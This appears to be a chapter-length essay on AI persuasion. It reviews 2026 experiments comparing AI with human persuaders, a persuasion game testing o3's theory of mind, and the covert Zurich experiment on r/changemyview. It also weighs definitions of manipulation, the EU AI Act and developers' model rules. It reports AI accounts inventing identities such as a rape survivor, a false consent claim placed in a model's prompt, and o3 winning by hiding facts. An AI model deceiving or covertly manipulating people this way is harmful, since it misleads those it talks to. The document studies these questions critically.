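The strongest recent evidence on AI persuasion suggests that matching arguments to the listener matters little. It comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June 2026 by a team that includes several of the same researchers. Its experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, an AI system or a human persuader tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question by text. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

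AI was more persuasive than every human group. It moved attitudes 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment on donations, AI raised giving to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

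None of the experiments randomly varied whether the AI tailored its case, so they can't measure the effect of tailoring directly, but two results offer indirect evidence. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The AI, which was instructed to persuade with information, kept a significant advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups of listeners. The comparison between human strategies is weak evidence, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when they ran out of facts.

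The researchers think the AI won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

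The limit on length and speed reduced more than the number of claims. For example, people felt less understood by the slower AI, though their ratings of its arguments fell almost twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood. So the number of claims is probably a large part of the explanation, but may not be all of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. They suggest, as one possibility, that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to her. If so, making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener. For example, if each claim independently had a 5% chance of swaying a particular person, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 claims would sway her.

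| Persuader | Claims | Chance that each one sways her | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace, no tailoring | 12 | 5% | 46% |
| Human pace, tailored | 12 | 10% | 72% |
| AI pace, no tailoring | 37 | 5% | 85% |

With these invented numbers, doubling the quality of each claim helps a lot, but less than tripling the number of claims. The example also suggests that fit should matter more where space is short, as in a text message to a friend. The evidence for that is poor, since the 2024 microtargeting experiment used single texts and tailoring them didn't help.

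In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Facts may also change opinions on the policy questions more easily than they change a moral stance. Someone who opposes assisted dying because he thinks life is sacred might hear 37 statistics about palliative care, none of which bears on his reason.

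### A game that requires knowing the listener

If AI can persuade people just by saying a lot, its success doesn't show that it understands them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested for that understanding with a game in which saying a lot should not be enough to persuade.

A persuader tries to get a listener to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The listener likes some of these effects and dislikes others. The persuader knows all the facts, but the listener knows only some of them.

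In each game, the listener starts out preferring C but would choose B if she learned everything. She will choose A only if she learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others. In one game, the persuader wins by revealing that A speeds up development, which the listener likes, and that C reduces safety, which she also cares about. If he also reveals that B would improve both speed and public trust, he loses.

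Two of the nine facts in a game are needed, two are fatal and five are irrelevant. A persuader who states six at random, possibly with repeats, avoids both fatal ones with probability (7/9)⁶, or 22%. If he avoids them, he has a 34% chance of having mentioned both needed ones. His chance of winning is therefore 0.22 × 0.34, or about 7.5%, and no other number of random facts gives a better chance.

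In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued. In the "hidden" condition, he had to find out by asking questions such as "Which of these effects matter to you?" Moore and colleagues call the ability to find this out and then plan what to say *planning theory of mind*. It requires more than predicting what a character in a story will do, because the persuader has to notice what he doesn't know about the listener and learn it from her.

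At first, the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal given what it knew. In later experiments, human listeners either played the same role with assigned values or chose according to their own values. The table shows how often people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, got the listener to choose their proposal.

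| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with her own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with her own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When the listener was a program, o3 did very well if it was shown the listener's mental state, but no better than chance if it had to ask about it (the hidden condition). In that condition, it asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts per game. With human listeners, it asked fewer than one question per game on average and still won about half the time.

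People with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have on the same information, so mistakes don't fully explain why o3 persuaded them. They may have volunteered what they wanted to know, which saved o3 from asking. They could also break a tie in o3's favour, while the program always stuck with its first choice. But the same conversations would rarely have persuaded the program, so there were other reasons too. In one transcript, o3 tried to change what the listener valued, arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

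#### What the game can show about understanding

Persuading a user is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has understood her. If she finds its case for assisted dying compelling, for example, it may have used arguments that work on most people.

The failure in the hidden condition is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues think o3 lacks causal understanding, meaning that it relies on associations between cues and tactics and doesn't model the beliefs that produce a choice. They also acknowledge other explanations, such as poor planning or confusion at a listener who never helps. The 65% in the revealed condition suggests that o3 could use information about a mind once it had it. Its main problem may have been failing to recognise that it needed to ask, and later models may ask more. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it judges a quarrel without finding out whether the user warned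 her friend.

The last row of the table is some of the best evidence for tailoring. o3 won 94% of games when it had a real person's survey answers about the issue, and 43% when it didn't. Those answers are a far better guide to what will persuade her than her age is. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers had discarded more than half of the games in that experiment because the listener's first choice didn't match her stated values. When they relaxed that rule, the difference was no longer significant.

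The game also weakens Street's conjecture that better theory of mind makes a model a more dangerous manipulator. Better theory of mind may still have that effect, but a model evidently doesn't need much of it to change people's minds.

### Sincere reasons and borrowed ones

Whether reframing works is a separate question from whether it treats the listener well. One argument in its favour is that most policies can be supported for several reasons. Someone who favours same-sex marriage because of equality can truthfully add that many gay couples are devoted to their country and their communities. A listener who cares about loyalty has reason to want to know this. A speaker who left it out because it wasn't her own main reason would be a less helpful guide to the issue, and if she insisted on equality, she would in effect be demanding that the listener adopt her values before she will talk to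 him.

Reframing also takes some effort to understand the other person. Bownds (2016) includes the suggestion that we might view it less as strategy than as "real, substantive perspective taking". On this view, the user who works out how assisted dying looks to a friend who prizes loyalty has learned something about him, whether or not she convinces him.

The health insurance article encouraged conservatives to support Obamacare out of disgust at disease among the uninsured. A liberal who made this argument might accept the factual part, since untreated infections do spread, and still be appalled at the idea that disgust is the reason to help sick people. If a reader replied that the country should keep such people at a distance, the liberal would object, although disgust supports that conclusion at least as well. Even if every sentence in the article were true, she would be pandering, because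 she would be using a reason she rejects and strengthening an attitude she thinks is wrong.

People treat a speaker's reasons partly as testimony, so it matters whether the speaker believes them. When the user tells her friend that loyalty requires letting a dying man go, he is likely to assume that she has thought about loyalty and believes this. If she doesn't, he is relying on a judgement that nobody has made. A defender might answer that an argument is as good as its premises, whoever offers it. That would be right if listeners could check everything, but they are bad at catching errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

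A speaker can avoid much of the problem by saying openly that she doesn't hold the reason she is offering. An atheist can tell a religious friend, "I don't share your faith, but doesn't it ask you to be merciful to animals?" He can still find the argument good, and he can judge better than she can whether she has understood his religion. One test of whether a listener is weighing the reason itself is whether the argument would keep its force if he learned that the speaker gives that reason no weight. If it wouldn't, he is relying on a false impression of her.

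Some people seem reluctant to use an argument matched to the listener, even when they think it is more persuasive. Of the liberals who recognised Feinberg and Willer's loyalty argument as the more persuasive one, 20% said they wouldn't use it, and 6% of conservatives felt the same about a fairness argument for military spending. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* reports that in later experiments with larger samples, conservatives were again more willing than liberals to promote their causes in whatever moral language was available. The reluctance may reflect scruples about honesty, but some people may just not want to sound like the other side.

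A speaker can mislead with true and sincere reasons by choosing which ones to give. In Moore's game, the persuader can win by revealing only true effects that the listener really cares about. But he wins by hiding the facts that would have led her to choose B. A respectful persuader would have to mention B, or at least answer honestly if she asked about it, and would then often lose.

#### Whose reasons a chatbot gives

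A standard of sincerity is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear that a language model has reasons of its own. A model that can argue as a liberal or a conservative on request might argue for the same conclusion equally forcefully to two users, appealing to compassion with one and loyalty with the other. Neither user would find out unless they compared their conversations. They would be even less likely to notice if the model had inferred their values from earlier conversations, as researchers did from people's posting histories in a covert experiment on Reddit.

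Developers could test for this without settling whether models have beliefs. They could take an argument that a model gave a conservative user, show it to the same model in a conversation with a progressive user, and ask how strong it is. If the model called the argument decisive in the first conversation and weak in the second, it was telling at least one of the users what would work on them. A model that introduced the argument as "a consideration that may matter to you" would be less likely to contradict itself, because a consideration can matter to one person and not to another.

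The user who asked for help with her friend will make the argument herself, which adds another complication. The chatbot could write her a moving paragraph about loyalty to the dying that she doesn't believe. It could also ask whether she thinks loyalty is relevant. If she says no, she can still raise loyalty with her friend as a question about his own values, and he may have an answer she hasn't thought of.

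## The r/changemyview experiment and the rules on manipulation

In an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people who didn't know they were talking to a machine. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them, so the deltas provide a public record of persuasion.

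The accounts were active from November 2024 to March 2025, and the forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. The researchers remain anonymous. They reported their results only in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), and never published the full paper, so none of the success rates below has been peer reviewed.

### What the accounts did

A program discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, the models writing the reply also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

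The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers say they read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The users had not consented, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the model in the profiling prompt that users had "provided informed consent" and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

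| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that the personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But they found little sign that profiling users made the replies more persuasive. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the 1.2-point gap between personalised and generic replies has a margin of error of about 8 points. The profiling, one of the most resented parts of the experiment, may have had no effect on persuasion.

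The comparison with people is also unreliable. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped the 55% that were later deleted, leaving 478. They don't say whether they did the same for the human baseline. If few people award a delta before deleting a post, dropping deleted posts raises the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is still well above the human baseline of 2.7%, but only about half the average for the three conditions.

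### Invented lives

Some of the accounts described personal experiences that the AI had invented. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. Others posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother.

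Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them and found that 42.9% contained a first-person claim to an identity or experience. Many of these claims were probably minor, since a remark like "I work in tech" would count. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

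The Decoder suggests that the false identities belonged to the personalised condition. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, but if each condition produced about a third of them, the personalised replies alone couldn't account for the 42.9% that used false identities.

The false identities also make the success rates harder to interpret. A poster who changed their view after a reply from a supposed rape survivor may have been deferring to his experience, and a human commenter who invented the same experience might have done just as well. The experiment compared AI accounts that often lied with people who presumably lied less, so it can't show how much of the AI's advantage came from better arguments.

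### The responses

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, when the researchers described it as work on reducing polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after the accounts had finished posting. The moderators complained that the researchers had added personalisation without a new ethical review.

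Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes messages in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. An offline test isn't a full substitute, because it can't show whether people in a live argument change their minds. However, the researchers ran the study without first asking the moderators, who had helped other researchers who did ask.

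The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also apologised to the forum's users and permanently stopped using the data.

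The abstract says that no user ever said they suspected the comments came from AI, and that this suggests AI botnets could go unnoticed. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both may be true, since Reddit has information that its users can't see.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and a definition broad enough to cover everything the accounts did may also cover ordinary tact. Suppose the user who broke her promise asks another friend, Ruth, whether she behaved badly. Ruth thinks she did, but waits until the user has calmed down and sympathises with her about her hard week before saying that he was counting on her. Ruth has chosen her words so that the user will listen, and she doesn't tell her this.

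#### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The Zurich accounts hid that an AI was writing, that some replies drew on a profile of the person they answered, and that the life stories were false. They didn't hide that they were trying to change people's minds, since users of r/changemyview know that commenters are there to do that.

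Ruth probably isn't manipulating anyone on this definition. The user could work out that Ruth is being gentle, or ask her, and can still decide freely. But the definition works less well for manipulation that happens in plain sight. If the friend who is moving house sighs and says he'll carry the wardrobe by himself despite his bad back, the user can see what he is doing and may give in anyway.

#### Influence that bypasses reason

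Sunstein (2016) proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that influence is manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition handles the wardrobe example better, since a sigh isn't a reason. Ruth isn't manipulative under it either, because she gives the user a reason and helps her think about it. The word "sufficiently" leaves the boundary vague, which Sunstein accepts.

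On this definition, much of the Zurich experiment may not have been manipulation, because the accounts gave arguments, and posters considered and answered them. Even inventing a survivor was not clearly manipulation, since someone who takes a survivor's testimony seriously is reasoning well, but from false evidence. The definition could be widened to cover false evidence, on the grounds that it prevents people from reasoning about the world as it is, but every lie would then be manipulation, and the definition would no longer single out influence that bypasses reason.

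#### Deception and weakness

Rudinow argues in *Manipulation* (1978) that a manipulator tries to motivate someone's behaviour by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. Under this definition, posing as the invented survivor clearly counts as manipulation. An AI account that gave a good argument and claimed no false identity was manipulative only if believing it was human helped persuade the poster.

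It is less clear whether using the profiles was manipulative. Knowing that a poster is probably a conservative in his fifties doesn't reveal a weakness, and a reply that starts from his values may treat him with more respect than one that ignores them. A model would be exploiting a weakness if it used the same posting history to find that he was lonely and then befriended him to win the argument. By contrast, Ruth knows that the user is easily shamed and takes account of this weakness by not shaming her.

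Jaidka and Ahmed looked for signs that the accounts exploited common errors of reasoning. They found, for example, that 43.8% of comments relied on a vivid case to suggest that something was common. But people argue from anecdotes too, and Jaidka and Ahmed compared the accounts with human commenters on how they claimed authority and expressed disagreement, but not on errors of reasoning. Their study therefore can't show that the accounts exploited these errors more than ordinary commenters do.

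| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Deception or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument from an undisclosed AI | Yes | No | Only if seeming human helped |
| Argument fitted to a secret profile | Yes | Probably not | Only if it plays on a weakness |
| Invented survivor | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Friend sighing over the wardrobe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth's careful timing | Probably not | No | No |

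These verdicts simplify the theories. Susser and colleagues, for instance, also think that manipulators typically exploit vulnerabilities, which brings their view closer to Rudinow's. Still, the middle column shows why it is risky to define manipulation only by whether it bypasses reason. AI persuaders are good at supplying arguments and claims, so a definition limited to influence without arguments would miss most of what could go wrong with them.

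### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, draws on all three ideas and adds a requirement of harm. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it when four conditions hold together:

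- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

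Distorting people's behaviour is enough to meet the second condition, even unintentionally, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive, so a system that openly pressed people in serious debt to take out ruinous loans might break the rule.

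#### Persuasion and personalisation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish prohibited manipulation from lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent and respectful of autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, if the information is accurate and people can still weigh it and choose freely. Personalisation isn't manipulative in itself, so an advertiser may use people's preferences to choose what to show them. But the Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages that a system tailors to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities, if they influence the person enough to cause significant harm.

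Ruth is safe under these rules, and so is a chatbot that imitates her. Nothing in them requires bluntness.

#### Would the Act have covered the Zurich accounts?

The invented identities look like deceptive techniques, and a poster who relied on one was less able to make an informed decision. The main obstacle is the fourth condition, significant harm. One example in the abstract is about whether to pay teachers more in understaffed subjects. A person who changes her mind about that has hardly suffered significant harm, and a new opinion may not even count as a decision under the Act. Harm is easier to argue in the threads about sexual violence, where a real survivor might have confided in an account whose own story was invented. The Commission counts psychological harm, but it would have to be significant, and nobody has published evidence of how these users were affected.

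Article 5(1)(b) fits the experiment even less well. Of the five attributes that the profiling model guessed, which included political orientation, only age is on the Act's list. Guessing someone's age does not in itself exploit a vulnerability that comes with it.

There are other obstacles to applying the ban to this experiment. It took effect when the experiment was mostly over. Switzerland is outside the EU, although the Act can reach foreign operators if people in the EU use a system's output. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Zurich team could have invoked that exemption. Jaidka and Ahmed summarise Article 5 as a ban on manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and impair informed decisions, but they leave out the requirement of harm, which would probably have decided this case.

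Article 50 of the Act is closer to what Reddit's users complained about. It requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, and it needs no proof of harm. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) explains that the article became applicable on 2 August 2026. If someone repeated the experiment in the EU today, failure to disclose the AI would be easier to prove than manipulation, though the research exemption could still matter.

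### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how their models should behave. The rules in them cover far more conversations than the EU's prohibition, because they apply even without significant harm.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

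Anthropic's standard of honesty for Claude is stricter than the one most people apply to themselves. Claude should not tell white lies or create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, but should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It should also generally avoid being deliberately vague. These rules would let Claude talk to the user as Ruth does, but would discourage Ann's "It wasn't terrible" as a verdict on a bad poem, even if most listeners would guess what she meant.

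The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* put more weight on whose purposes the model is serving. Under them, the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. By default, it should not mislead users by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It may adapt its tone and empathise with a user's view, but it should not change its own position just to agree with her. If developers could reliably train models to follow these rules, that would prevent much of the flattery in moral advice.

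The *Model Spec* also allows the assistant to write persuasive political content for a broad audience, but not content aimed at manipulating the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups. The personalised condition would be hard to reconcile with that rule when the post was political. The generic condition might comply, although in practice each reply was addressed to one person.

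Neither document would necessarily have stopped the experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and in the profiling step they told the model that everyone had agreed to take part. A model given this assurance has much less reason to refuse. Rules for models therefore need to be combined with rules for the people using them. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025 already restricted false online engagement and required disclosure when people were interacting with an automated system.

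### What a disclosure test would allow

Anthropic's test is whether the influencer would be comfortable disclosing the influence. Two related tests are whether the person influenced would object if she found out, and whether the influence would still work if she knew about it in advance. The three tests can give different results for the Zurich experiment.

The researchers seem to have been fairly comfortable. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they wrote in the abstract that they would disclose the study when it ended, did so, and at first defended it as having benefits that "substantially outweigh its risks". But the result of a comfort test depends on the conscience of the person applying it. Many users objected when they found out, so the experiment failed the second test.

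The third test gives different results for different parts of the experiment. If an account had said "I'm an AI, and here is an argument against your view," its argument would have been just as logical, though the moderators would have removed the comment under the forum's rules. The researchers' claim that disclosure made the study unfeasible therefore doesn't show that the arguments were persuasive only if the AI was kept secret. A profiled reply might have begun, "I read your last 100 posts and guessed that you're a conservative man in your fifties, so I've chosen an argument about tradition." The argument would still be as sound, but many people would find the profiling creepy and stop reading. An account posing as a rape survivor would have had no testimony to offer if it had admitted that it had never been raped.

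So a disclosure test would permit AI arguments under a clear label, and perhaps personalised ones with the poster's permission. It would forbid the invented identities in any version. Ruth passes all three tests. If the user asked whether Ruth had been choosing her words, Ruth could say yes, because she wanted the user to hear what she was saying, and the user would probably be grateful.

#### Disclosed influence still works

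One objection to disclosure tests is that knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and some also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

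| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, but 98% to 99% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. This limits how far the result applies to r/changemyview, where people thought the accounts were human and would have learned something new from a label. Persuasive intent was already obvious on that forum, so disclosing it might have had much less effect there than in this study.

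Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the shift in their views by about half. That is a large effect, though some of it may come from learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. The experiment doesn't show what caused the remaining 6.3-point shift. People may have been persuaded by good arguments, which is no cause for complaint, or they may have believed claims they couldn't check, in which case they were misled despite the warning.

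*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) also suggests that secrecy isn't what makes AI persuasive. In this field experiment, some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, so this isn't a fair comparison of secret and open persuasion. Still, a rule against only hidden persuasion wouldn't cover the open kind, which moved attitudes more.

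Disclosure also depends on someone telling the truth about the system, and people may start to ignore a notice they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit. They suggest building on the EU's separate regulation of political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient, but doesn't cover chatbots.

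This makes disclosure more useful for catching manipulation than for excusing it. There is good reason to suspect an influence that would stop working if the listener knew about it, but one that still works can also be bad for her. A chatbot could tell a user that its training rewarded replies people enjoy, and then tell her that her friend will understand. She might still believe the reassurance because she was hoping to hear it.
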